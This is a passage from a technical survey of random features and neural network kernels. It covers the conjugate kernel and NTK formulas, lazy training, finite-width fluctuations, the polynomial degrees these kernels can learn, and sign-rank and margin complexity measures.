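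Adding up the products gives the conjugate kernel plus a term (x·x') · (1/m) Σⱼ vⱼ², where the sum includes only the units that are active on both inputs. The output weights also start as standard normal draws, so vⱼ² averages 1. A unit is active on both inputs with probability (π − θ)/2π, by the same window argument as before. The mean NTK is therefore

(1/2π) · |x||x'| · (sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ).

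For inputs of length 1, this equals 1 when the angle between them is 0°, 0.471 at 60° and 0.159 at 90°. The two kernels agree at 90° because x·x' = 0, which makes the extra term zero.

Deeper networks have a recursion for the NTK as well. With κ₀(u) = 1 − arccos(u)/π and the doubled scaling, Bietti and Bach state it for inputs on the unit sphere as

Θ⁽⁰⁾(u) = u, Θ⁽ˡ⁾(u) = Θ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(u) · κ₀(κ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(u)) + κ⁽ˡ⁾(u).

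The last term comes from the output weights, and the product comes from all the weights below them. The table shows both kernels, rescaled so that identical inputs give 1.

| Angle between inputs | Conjugate, 1 hidden layer | NTK, 1 hidden layer | Conjugate, 10 hidden layers | NTK, 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 90° | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

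The NTK of the deep network still distinguishes identical inputs from different ones, but its value hardly depends on how different they are. *On the Random Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hu and Huang, 2021) cites a 2020 result that the infinitely wide NTK degenerates to this form as the depth goes to infinity.

### Lazy training

The NTK describes training well when the network stays close to its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

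f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩.

The right-hand side is the initial output plus a linear predictor on the gradient features, with θ − θ₀ as its weight vector. This approximation is accurate for any smooth model at the very start of training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call it lazy training when the approximation stays accurate until training stops, which is more surprising.

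Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts α(w² − 1), starting from w = 1, and the target is 1. With α = 1, the exact solution is w = 1.414, where the model's slope is 41% larger than at the start. The linearised model reaches the target at w = 1.5, where the true output is 1.25. With α = 100, the exact solution is w = 1.005, the slope grows by only 0.5%, and the linearised solution gives a true output of 1.0025. With a larger output scale α, the weight moves less before the model reaches the target, and the model is almost linear over that shorter distance.

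For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy if

(distance from the initial output to the target) × (curvature of the model) / (slope of the model)²

is much smaller than 1. In the example, this quantity is 1/(2α). If the initial output is zero, then over any fixed training time the gap between the model's predictions and the linearised model's shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Neural networks are not special in this respect, and almost any parametric model becomes lazy when the learner scales up its output.

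In a wide network, the number of units acts as the scale. Suppose the output is a(m) times the sum of m hidden units' contributions. Under mild conditions, the quantity above is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·a(m)). The standard choice a(m) = 1/√m makes both terms vanish as the network widens, so training becomes lazy. The mean-field scaling, a(m) = 1/m, leaves the second term at 1. The hidden weights then move noticeably during training however wide the network is, and the kernel changes with them. In the NTK literature, "the infinite-width limit" means the limit under the 1/√m scaling.

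### From gradient descent to kernel regression

Consider gradient descent with very small steps on the squared loss. Each weight changes at the rate −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ, where the sum runs over the training examples. Multiplying by ∂f(x)/∂θₚ and summing over the weights gives the rate at which the output at any input x changes:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Here K is the NTK at the current weights. The equation is exact at every width, but it is hard to solve because K changes with the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers widen, K converges to a fixed limit at initialisation and stays there during training. In this limit the equation is linear. Training errors that lie along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue λ shrink as e^(−λt).

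The eigenvalues can be very unequal. On 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The largest belongs to a nearly constant function, so a very wide network fits that component about 42 times as fast as the next.

If training runs to the end, the prediction at x is

k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ f₀(X)],

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs, K is now their kernel matrix, f₀ is the untrained network and f₀(X) lists its outputs on the training inputs. The first term is kernel ridge regression with the penalty λ taken to zero. Suppose there is one training example, with label 1. The table above then gives the first term directly for a network with one hidden layer. It is 0.47 at an input 60° away and 0.16 at a perpendicular one.

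The bracketed term depends on the random starting weights, and it does not vanish at infinite width. The outputs of an infinitely wide untrained network are Gaussian, and their covariance is the conjugate kernel, also called the neural network Gaussian process kernel. Two such networks with different starting weights, trained on the same data, agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere, even though they have the same NTK. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) removes the bracketed term by multiplying the network's output by a small constant.

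Arora and colleagues also prove the equivalence for networks of finite width. They show that a ReLU network trained to convergence predicts within ε of NTK regression at any given test point, with high probability, once its width exceeds an unspecified polynomial in the number of examples, the depth, 1/ε and the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Jacot and colleagues instead let the layers become infinitely wide one after another, and their result covers a finite training time.

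If the learner trains only the output weights, the same argument leads to regression with the conjugate kernel. Daniely proved in 2017 that gradient descent on the full network, if it is wide enough, can also learn the functions in this kernel's space.

### Which object is random

At finite width, each draw of the weights gives a different feature map and a different kernel, both for the conjugate kernel and for the NTK. At infinite width and under the standard scaling, neither kernel depends on the draw. The random weights then only serve to approximate a fixed kernel that the learner could compute from the recursions above. (Whether the random kernel of a finite network can do something that its mean cannot is a separate question.)

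With one hidden layer, the average of the finite-width kernel over draws is exactly the infinite-width kernel. In deeper networks this still holds for K(x, x), but for two different inputs the average differs slightly from the infinite-width kernel. This is because κ₁ is curved, so applying it to a fluctuating first-layer kernel and then averaging gives a different result from applying it to the average. The difference seems to be small in practice. Jacot and colleagues drew ten networks of depth 4 at width 500 and ten at width 10,000. The average NTK was very close at the two widths, though the individual kernels varied much more at 500. After 200 steps of training, the NTK had grown visibly in the narrower networks but had barely changed in the wider ones.

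### How large the fluctuations are

For one hidden layer of m units and an input of length 1, the doubled conjugate kernel K(x, x) is an average of m terms 2·max(0, w·x)². Each term is zero with probability 1/2. It has mean 1 and mean square 6, so its variance is 5. The relative variance of the kernel is therefore 5/m, which gives a typical error of 22% with 100 hidden units. Random-phase Fourier features estimate K(x, x) for their own kernel with a typical error of 7%, also with 100 features, so the same precision takes ten times as many ReLU features. For two perpendicular inputs, the typical error of the ReLU kernel with 100 units is 0.095, about the same as for Fourier features.

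The two-layer NTK varies a little less. The relative variance of K(x, x) is 3/m because the kernel adds two weakly correlated estimates.

Each further layer multiplies the squared length of its input by a new random factor, which is independent of the earlier layers because Gaussian weights have no preferred direction. Hu and Huang use this to find the exact distribution of the conjugate kernel K(x, x), a product of independent factors, one per hidden layer. With L hidden layers of width m, its relative variance is (1 + 5/m)ᴸ − 1, or roughly e^(5L/m) − 1. The table gives the typical error relative to the mean.

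| Hidden layers | Width 100 | Width 1,000 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 7% | 2% |
| 10 | 79% | 23% | 7% |
| 100 | 1,140% | 80% | 23% |

For moderate ratios, the error depends almost entirely on depth divided by width, so a network with ten times as many layers must be ten times as wide to have the same error. The general convergence theorems require much larger widths. For a relative error of about ε in the NTK, the bound in Arora and colleagues requires a width of order L⁶/ε⁴, which for ten hidden layers and ε = 0.1 is 10¹⁰ before constants and logarithms. The variance formula suggests that a width of about 5,000 is enough for the conjugate kernel K(x, x) at the same depth and error.

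The errors are also skewed. When depth L and width m grow together, Hu and Huang show that K(x, x) follows a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has variance 5L/m. With 100 layers of 100 units, half of all draws fall below about 8% of the mean, because rare, very large values pull the mean up.

### Depth that grows with width

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the NTK behaves in the same way. In a fully connected ReLU network of depth L and width m, the ratio of the average of K(x, x)² to the square of the average of K(x, x) lies between two constant multiples of e^(5L/m), where the constants don't depend on L or m. If depth and width grow in fixed proportion, the NTK does not converge to a fixed kernel, even though the width goes to infinity.

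Because its constants are unspecified, this theorem gives the growth rate of the fluctuations but little information about their size when L/m is small. Hu and Huang partly fill this gap by showing that the contribution of any single layer's weights to the NTK K(x, x) has exactly the same distribution as the conjugate kernel, up to a fixed factor. They also bound the whole NTK's ratio above by e^(5L/m) itself, apart from terms that vanish as the width grows.

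Hanin and Nica also calculated how far the NTK moves in the first step of training on a single example. The average change, relative to the kernel's mean and per unit of learning rate, is of order (L²/(m·d)) · e^(5L/m), where d is the input dimension. At fixed depth this falls as 1/m, which agrees with the frozen kernel of the standard limit. If depth, width and input dimension all grow together, the change is as large as the kernel, so the network can adapt its features to the data. They warn that such networks train stably only when L/m is fairly small, and conjecture that a useful regime exists where the ratio is small but not zero.

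Their calculation stops after one step. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) describes an infinite hierarchy of equations for following the kernel further, in which a kernel of three inputs determines how fast the NTK changes, a kernel of four inputs determines how fast the three-input kernel changes, and so on. The hope is that the first few equations are enough to calculate corrections of order 1/m.

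Shortcut connections can keep the kernel's random error from growing with depth. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so a block whose output is small multiplies the squared length by a factor close to 1. Hu and Huang find that the variance of the logarithm of the conjugate kernel is then 4/m times the sum of the blocks' relative sizes, where m is the width and a block's relative size is the average squared length of its output for an input of length 1. If the designer shrinks the blocks as their number grows, so that this sum stays at 1, a network of width 1,000 has a typical error of about 6% at any depth. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) derives a tangent kernel for a network with shortcuts by increasing its depth instead of its width. Its motivation is that the usual width-based kernel either performs markedly worse on deep networks or requires unnatural initialisation.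 *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) studies the joint scaling of depth and width in convolutional networks, which Hanin and Nica had left for later work.

### Small errors in every entry, large errors in the matrix

A learner with n training examples uses the whole n × n kernel matrix, which can be far from its mean even when each entry is close to its own mean. A matrix built from m features has rank at most m, so with 1,000 hidden units and 2,000 examples, at least half of the eigenvalues of the conjugate kernel matrix are zero, even though the typical error of a diagonal entry is only 7%. The infinite-width matrix generally has no zero eigenvalues. The rank limit affects the NTK only at much larger n, because the NTK has many more features.

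Fan and Wang, in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, study networks with nearly perpendicular inputs and a width that grows in proportion to the number of examples. As these networks grow, the overall distribution of each kernel's eigenvalues becomes predictable and stops depending on the random draw. For the conjugate kernel, Fan and Wang obtain this distribution by applying the Marchenko–Pastur map, a formula from random matrix theory, once for each layer. This prediction differs from the infinite-width one because the map accounts for how a limited number of units spreads out the eigenvalues.

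*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) studies networks whose kernels adapt to the data during training. At width N, these kernels fluctuate by about 1/√N around their infinite-width limit, which generally adds variance to the predictions. When N is comparable to the number of examples, the paper treats the kernels as random matrices whose eigenvalues differ substantially from those at infinite width.

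## Which functions can these kernels learn?

A feature map is universal if linear predictors on it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough features. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) credits earlier work with showing that random ReLU units and the NTK features of a finite network are both universal. Universality does not limit how many features are needed, and in high dimension the number can be extremely large.

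Which functions a kernel can learn also depends on whether the network's ReLU units have a bias. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, any combination of ReLU units without a bias is a linear function plus a function that takes the same value at x and −x. No number of such units can approximate x₁³ on a sphere around the origin. Likewise, the series for κ₁ has no odd powers after 0.5u. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, avoid the problem by shifting the ReLU to max(0, z − 0.5). Bietti and Bach instead add the product of each unit with each input coordinate, which changes the kernel to (1 + u)κ₁(u). A second hidden layer also restores the odd powers.

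### The norm that a target needs

The cost of learning a function with a kernel depends on the weight norm R. Write the kernel in terms of its eigenvalues and eigenfunctions,

K(x, x') = Σⱼ μⱼ ψⱼ(x) ψⱼ(x'),

where the functions ψⱼ are uncorrelated under the input distribution and have mean square 1. For a target f = Σⱼ cⱼψⱼ, the shortest weight vector that reproduces f has squared length

R² = Σⱼ cⱼ²/μⱼ.

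A universal kernel gives every eigenfunction a positive eigenvalue, so any finite combination of eigenfunctions has a finite norm R. But R is very large for a target that relies on eigenfunctions with tiny eigenvalues, and the number of examples in the norm-based guarantee grows as R²/ε². Daniely (2017) notes in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* that no algorithm with the same guarantee can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

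### Eigenvalues fall with the degree

For inputs of equal length, the kernels of fully connected networks depend only on the cosine u of the angle between them. If the inputs are also uniformly distributed, symmetry determines the eigenfunctions. On random ±1 bits, they are the parity functions, which are products of some of the bits, and the degree of a parity is the number of bits in the product. On the sphere, they are the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials of a given degree that are uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree. All eigenfunctions of the same degree have the same eigenvalue.

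A short calculation on d bits shows how large that eigenvalue is. There u = (1/d) · Σᵢ xᵢx'ᵢ, and squaring it gives

u² = 1/d + (2/d²) · Σ (xᵢxⱼ)(x'ᵢx'ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs i < j. The term u² therefore spreads almost all of its weight evenly over the d(d − 1)/2 products of two bits, and each product gets 2/d². In the same way, uᵏ spreads its weight over roughly dᵏ/k! products of k bits, and each gets about k!/dᵏ.

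The table applies this to the conjugate kernel κ₁ of one hidden ReLU layer, with d = 100. The R² column is for a target with mean square 1 and only terms of the row's degree. The last two columns use an approximation from Mei and colleagues for large n, in which ridge regression multiplies the target's component along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue μ by nμ/(nμ + λ), with λ = 1 here.

| Degree | Eigenfunctions | Eigenvalue μ | R² | Recovered, n = 10,000 | Recovered, n = 1,000,000 |
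|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.005 | 200 | 98% | 99.98% |
| 2 | 4,950 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 31,000 | 24% | 97% |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ | 0.003% | 0.3% |

With 10,000 examples, the learner has fit the linear part of the target and about a quarter of the quadratic part. With a million, it fits the rest of the quadratic part but very little of the degree-4 part. Gradient descent on a very wide network learns these parts in the same order, because the error shrinks fastest along directions with large eigenvalues.

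Depth hardly changes this. Bietti and Bach proved that, for a fixed input dimension, the eigenvalues of deep ReLU conjugate kernels and NTKs fall with the degree at the same rate as those of the kernels with one hidden layer, apart from the odd degrees that the one-hidden-layer kernels lack.

### What each degree costs

In 100 dimensions there are 5,050 quadratic monomials, made up of 100 squares and 4,950 products. Fitting an arbitrary quadratic function means determining a coefficient for each one, which takes at least 5,050 features and, without further knowledge of the target, about as many examples.

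Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved that a similar count limits random features even for a single target. They assume that the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions and that the hidden weights are random unit vectors. If d is large and the number of hidden units N lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), then for any target fixed in advance, the best linear predictor on the random features has nearly the same squared error as the best polynomial of degree ℓ. As N grows, the error therefore falls in steps, one each time N passes a power of d.

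The number of examples n limits learning in the same way. With infinitely many features and n well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), no predictor of the form Σᵢ aᵢK(xᵢ, x) beats the best polynomial of degree ℓ, and ridge regression matches it. This holds for every kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs, including the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth. The lower bound on n follows from the one on the number of features, because a weighted sum of K(xᵢ, x) is a linear predictor on n random features, with the training inputs serving as the random weights.

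With N hidden units, where N is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the conjugate kernel can fit polynomials of degree ℓ and the NTK can fit degree ℓ + 1, but the NTK has about d times as many features. In 100 dimensions, for example, 1,000 units let the conjugate kernel fit a linear function with 1,000 features and the NTK fit a quadratic one with about 100,000. Ghorbani and colleagues found no difference in approximation error between the two when they had the same number of trained weights.

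The table compares degrees 2 and 4 for d = 100. Its last row assumes the minimum of one feature and one example per monomial, with 8 bytes per number.

| | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Monomials of that degree | 5,050 | 4,421,275 |
| d^ℓ | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Size of the feature table | 0.2 gigabytes | 156 terabytes |

The theorems hold in the limit of large d and don't specify constant factors, so d^ℓ is only a rough guide at d = 100. The number of degree-ℓ monomials is smaller than d^ℓ by a factor of about ℓ!, or roughly 2 for quadratics and 24 for degree 4.

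Ghorbani and colleagues also ran simulations in up to 100 dimensions. One target was the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. Random shifted-ReLU features did no better on it than a constant prediction. NTK features learned this target in 30 and 50 dimensions, but did no better than a constant on the cubic Σᵢ (xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ). Both targets are easy for a network with about d units whose weights point along the coordinate axes. Random weights point in all directions, so few of them are useful.

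Real learners have a finite number of features, N, and of examples, n. Mei and colleagues proved that the smaller of N and n determines the highest degree of polynomial that can be learned, both for inputs on the sphere and for inputs made of random bits. They tested this in 50 dimensions on a polynomial of degree 4, whose parts of degree 1, 2, 3 and 4 have mean squares 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The theory predicts the following errors.

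| Smaller of N and n | Degree fitted | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 2,500 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2,500 to 125,000 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 125,000 to 6.25 million | 3 | 0.1 |
| above 6.25 million | 4 | 0 |

In the experiment, the error did not approach zero even when N and n were both near 125,000, and swapping N and n did not change the results. The error peaked sharply where N and n were about equal. Away from this peak, moderately more than n features gave nearly the best possible error, and adding more neither helped nor hurt.

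This is consistent with Rudi and Rosasco's theorem, which bounds the error by a multiple of R²/√n using √n·log n features, with the kernel and the dimension held fixed. For a quadratic target in 100 dimensions, R² is about 31,000. Ignoring constants, the bound is smaller than the error of predicting zero only once √n exceeds 31,000, and by then √n·log n is far above d² = 10,000.

The uniform distribution on the sphere is a strong assumption. *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) defends it as a natural reference case because standardised data in high dimension often lie close to a thin spherical shell. Real data may also lie near a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that how hard a function is to learn might then depend on the smaller dimension.

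Whether other methods can learn from far fewer than d^ℓ examples depends on the target function and the noise. For noisy data and arbitrary polynomials of degree ℓ on the sphere, *Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning* (2025) gives d^ℓ/n as the best possible error rate, so no method can do much better than a kernel. For bounded, noise-free, low-degree functions of d bits, *Subspace Uncertainty and Sharp Sampling Thresholds on the Boolean Cube* (2026) cites results in which the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of d. Such a function cannot spread its weight evenly over many monomials, so a learner can estimate all the coefficients from the same examples and discard the small ones, a selection step that ridge regression with these kernels lacks.

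### Gradient descent on the whole network

These results concern linear predictors on fixed features, whereas Daniely's theorem covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on all the weights of a multilayer network, for any input distribution. If the network is wide enough, the learning rate small enough and the number of steps large enough, then at some step the network's expected loss is within ε of that of the best function with norm at most M in the conjugate kernel's space. The theorem requires the output weights to start at zero and the loss to be convex with bounded slope, as the hinge loss is.

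The proof uses three facts. First, the random features of a wide layer approximate the kernel, so with high probability the network at initialisation can approximate the best function using output weights of small norm. Second, if SGD trained only the output weights, standard results for convex problems would guarantee success. Third, when the learning rate is proportional to 1/width, the hidden weights move so little that the same output weights remain good throughout training.

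Daniely shows that, for networks with depth between 2 and the logarithm of the input dimension, SGD learns constant-degree polynomials in polynomial time if their coefficients are not too large. The same holds for some simple logical formulas, such as an OR of a constant number of ANDs, but not for the class of all parities, which no kernel can learn efficiently. SGD also learns any continuous function on the sphere, but without a polynomial bound on the size of the network or the number of steps. All these results assume random biases, which remove the problem with odd degrees.

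A polynomial-time guarantee can still require an impractically large network. For constant depth, the required width is of order M⁶/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The quadratic target in the first table has M² = 31,000, so at ε = 0.1 the theorem requires about 3 × 10¹⁷ hidden units, before constants. Daniely illustrates the theorem's limits with a two-layer ReLU network that has n inputs and n hidden units. The theorem guarantees learning for a class that needs about n^(1/3) examples, whereas the class of all functions that the network can represent needs about n². For n = 1,000, these numbers are 10 and 1,000,000.

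Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, give a self-contained proof for one hidden layer, the hinge loss and a smooth activation σ that has a Taylor series. Its first part resembles Daniely's argument and shows that SGD does as well as the best short output weights on the frozen features. Next, they consider functions of the form

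f(x) = the average of g(w) σ(w·x) over random w, with |g(w)| ≤ C,

and show that r random units approximate such a function everywhere at the C/√r rate of random kitchen sinks. Finally, they construct a weighting g that turns this average into a given polynomial. A one-dimensional example shows the idea. Let w be uniform between −1 and 1, and let σ(z) = z + z². With g(w) = 3w, the average of 3w(wx + w²x²) is exactly x, because the average of w² is 1/3 and the average of w³ is 0. The weighting has picked out the linear term.

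Yehudai and Shamir state this last step as an exact identity, but it fails for σ(z) = eᶻ, one of the activations they allow. In that case, no integrable g on a bounded range of w makes the average exactly x. For imaginary x, the average tends to zero as |x| grows, by a standard fact about Fourier transforms, while x does not. A correct version would have to cancel several more Taylor terms and count the remaining ones as error. The general conclusion does not depend on this step, since Daniely's theorem also covers polynomials of constant degree.

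The paper's bound on C contains the factor (12d)^(2k²) for polynomials of degree k, and the width grows as C⁶. With d = 100 and k = 2, the factor is 4 × 10²⁴, and the theorem requires more than 10¹⁵⁰ hidden units. So the proof shows that the width grows polynomially in d for a fixed degree, but the power is too large for the bound to be useful in practice. The same paper also shows that random features can fail to learn a single ReLU unit unless their number or the size of their weights is unreasonably large.

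### Smooth functions

Most targets are not polynomials, but many are smooth. Hsu and colleagues study functions that change by at most L per unit of distance, known as L-Lipschitz functions, on the cube [−1, 1]^d with uniform inputs. They ask how many random ReLU units, with random biases, are necessary and sufficient for a root-mean-square error of ε. Their answer is

r = exp(Θ(min{(L²/ε²) · log(dε²/L² + 2), d · log(L²/(ε²d) + 2)})),

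where Θ means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor in the exponent.

If L/ε stays fixed as d grows, the number of units r grows as a power of d, with an exponent of order L²/ε². Halving the error therefore quadruples the exponent, as long as L²/ε² stays well below d. Once L/ε reaches about √d, r is exponential in d. A function with L = 1 on this cube has a standard deviation of at most 2/π ≈ 0.64 in any dimension, so a constant prediction already achieves ε = 0.64.

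The proof of the upper bound first approximates the target by a sum of slow waves, dropping the fast ones because a smooth function has little weight on them. Each wave varies along only one direction, so it can be written as an average of ReLU units with random weights and biases. Enough random units then approximate that average. The distribution of the units depends on L, ε and d, but not on the target.

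The lower bound comes from counting uncorrelated sine waves. The functions √2·sin(πk·x), where k is a nonzero vector of integers, have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with each other if we keep only one of k and −k. In 100 dimensions, 10,000 of these functions have one or two nonzero entries in k, all equal to ±1, and their Lipschitz constants are at most 2π. Linear combinations of r features span at most r dimensions, so with 5,000 features the squared error, averaged over these 10,000 waves, is at least one half. Unlike some other lower bounds for random features, this one holds however large the output weights are.

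### Fitting any labels on a finite set of points

A much weaker goal is to match only the labels of m given inputs, and one frozen random layer is enough to do this for any labels. Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026) proved this in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* for inputs whose pairwise angles all lie between θ and π − θ. If the layer has Gaussian weights and a constant times m/θ ReLU or sign units, then with high probability any m labels can be matched exactly by choosing the output weights. The number of units does not depend on the input dimension. An earlier bound for sign units grew exponentially with m.

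The proof adds hidden units one at a time and treats each as a list of its m outputs. Until these lists span all m dimensions, some coefficients aᵢ, not all zero, satisfy Σᵢ aᵢσ(xᵢ·w) = 0 for every unit so far. For sign units, if w moves across exactly one boundary xᵢ·w = 0 with aᵢ ≠ 0, the sum changes by 2aᵢ, so it cannot be zero on both sides. A small random change of w crosses exactly one such boundary with probability at least θ/2π. The old and new w have the same distribution, so the sum is nonzero for a new random unit with probability at least θ/4π, and such a unit adds a dimension to the span. The learner therefore needs at most 4πm/θ units on average. For 1,000 points at least 0.1 radians (about 6°) apart, this bound is about 126,000 units.

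Being able to fit any labels, even random ones, does not guarantee low loss on fresh data, because the fit may need large weights. For random ±1 labels y and an m × m kernel matrix K with ones on the diagonal, the shortest weight vector that fits the labels exactly has squared length yᵀK⁻¹y. Averaged over the labels, this is the sum of the eigenvalues of K⁻¹, which is at least m because the eigenvalues of K add up to m. The norm R is therefore typically √m or more, so the bound R/√m on the gap between training loss and fresh loss guarantees nothing. Becchetti and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the norm, which requires a somewhat greater width. For sign units, it implies that R² is at most about m/θ, up to a logarithmic factor.

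High-degree terms in the kernel explain how a learner can fit its training data exactly and still predict poorly on new inputs. Two random inputs in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine u of about 0.1, so u⁴ is about 0.0001 for different inputs and 1 for identical ones. A term like this lets the learner fit each training label while barely changing its predictions on other inputs. In the 50-dimensional experiment, the models with more features than examples fitted their training data exactly, but on new inputs they still could not fit a higher degree than the number of examples allowed.

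## How is the power of a random feature map measured?

The limits on learning polynomials hold for particular kernels. To measure what feature maps can do in general, learning theorists fix a hypothesis class and ask for the fewest features, or the shortest weight vector, that the best possible map needs for that class. This minimum depends on whether the map is allowed to be random and whether the predictor is allowed to make mistakes.

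| | No errors | Error up to ε |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed map** | Exact dimension complexity (sign-rank), margin complexity | Approximate sign-rank |
| **Random map** | Nothing new for finite classes | Probabilistic dimension complexity, probabilistic margin complexity |

The name sign-rank comes from writing a class as a table of +1s and −1s, with a row for each function and a column for each input. The number of features needed to reproduce the class exactly is the smallest rank of any real matrix with the same signs as the table.

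Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002), in *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces*, studied fixed maps and also allowed errors on a small share of the inputs. Kamath and colleagues extended this to random maps in 2020. Chornomaz and colleagues introduced approximate sign-rank in 2024.

### One class, two good maps

One example is a class of functions on N = 1,000 inputs, where hᵢ is +1 on input i and −1 on all others. Learning hᵢ means finding the one input where it is +1.

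One map places the inputs on a circle and uses the two coordinates and a constant as features. A straight line can separate any one point on the circle from the rest, so these three features reproduce the class exactly. But the line has to pass extremely close to the points on both sides, so the weight norm R is about 200,000 once we scale the feature vectors to length 1.

Another map has 1,001 features, one per input plus a constant. Input i has the value √(2/3) in its own position, √(1/3) in the constant position and 0 elsewhere. For the target hᵢ, the learner puts weight √6 on position i and −√3 on the constant. The output is 2 − 1 = 1 at input i and −1 at every other input. The weights have norm R = √(6 + 3) = 3 for any number of inputs.

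Dimension complexity is the smallest d that any map achieves, and margin complexity is the smallest R. The map with the smallest d may differ from the map with the smallest R, as it does here.

The number of features needed also depends on the loss. On a finite class, getting zero hinge loss takes no more features than getting the signs right, because the learner can multiply w by a large number. Getting zero squared loss requires outputs that equal the labels exactly, so the number of features needed is the rank of the ±1 table itself. For the marked-item class with 1,000 inputs, that rank is 1,000, while three features are enough for zero 0/1 loss.

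### The order of choices

The definitions differ mainly in the order in which their variables are chosen. Below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". φ is a feature map, 𝒫 a probability distribution over maps, h a function in the class, D a distribution of inputs and w a weight vector.

| Measure | Order | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact dimension complexity | ∃φ ∀h ∃w | right sign on every input |
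| Approximate sign-rank | ∃φ ∀h ∀D ∃w | error at most ε under D |
| Probabilistic dimension complexity | ∃𝒫 ∀D ∀h, draw φ, ∃w | error at most ε under D, averaged over φ |
| The same for a known distribution | ∀D ∃𝒫 ∀h, draw φ, ∃w | error at most ε under D, averaged over φ |

In the last two rows, w may depend on the draw of φ, on h and on D. The margin versions follow the same order but limit the length of w to R and the length of the feature vectors to 1. They also use the margin loss instead of the 0/1 loss. The approximate version that Ben-David and colleagues studied in 2002 counts errors on all inputs equally, so D is fixed as the uniform distribution.

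Approximate sign-rank requires one map that works for every pair of h and D. A random map may fail for a given pair on some draws, as long as the pair's error averaged over draws is small, and different draws may fail for different pairs.

The last two rows differ only in whether D comes before or after 𝒫. When D comes first, the learner can choose the map to suit D. For example, take the marked-item class with ε = 0.01. Fewer than 100 inputs can have a probability above 1%. The learner uses one feature for each of them, equal to +1 on that input and −1 elsewhere, plus a constant feature. If the marked item is one of these inputs, its feature equals the target function. Otherwise, always answering −1 is wrong at most 1% of the time. So 100 features are enough, even with a billion inputs.

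When 𝒫 comes first, an opponent can choose D and h together after seeing 𝒫. If the learner prepared for uniform inputs and kept only the constant feature, the opponent marks item i and puts half of the probability on it. The constant feature then errs half the time. Guessing 100 likely inputs in advance would almost never help among a billion. (For this class the circle map solves the problem, because its three features work for every D.)

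The construction for a known D extends to every class of small VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it is 1 for the marked-item class. David Haussler proved that a class of VC dimension V contains a list of at most c·V·(K/ε)^V functions, where c and K are universal constants, such that every h in the class disagrees with some function on the list with probability at most ε under D. The learner uses the listed functions as features and puts all the weight on the one closest to h. Kamath and colleagues use this to bound the known-distribution measure by the VC dimension alone. The map is fixed, and its size does not depend on the number of inputs.

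No such bound holds when one fixed map has to serve all input distributions. Bindua and colleagues proved that some classes with n inputs and VC dimension 2 have an approximate sign-rank of at least about √n/log²n. Requiring the same map for every distribution, rather than allowing a different map for each, can therefore raise the number of features needed from a constant to one that grows without limit as n grows. For random maps, Kamath and colleagues left open whether the distribution-free measure can be bounded in terms of the VC dimension.

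A small approximate sign-rank also means little unless ε is well below one half. Bindua and colleagues show that two features give every class on n inputs an approximate sign-rank of at most 2 at ε = 1/2 − 1/(2n). They place the inputs on a circle, with no two opposite each other, and draw a line through the origin that passes very close to the most likely input. Tilting the line slightly to either side of that input, and labelling the sides so that the input is classified correctly, gives two predictors with opposite answers on every other input. The better of the two is right on at least half of the remaining probability, so its error is at most ε, which is 49.95% for 1,000 inputs.

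### Variants of the random measure

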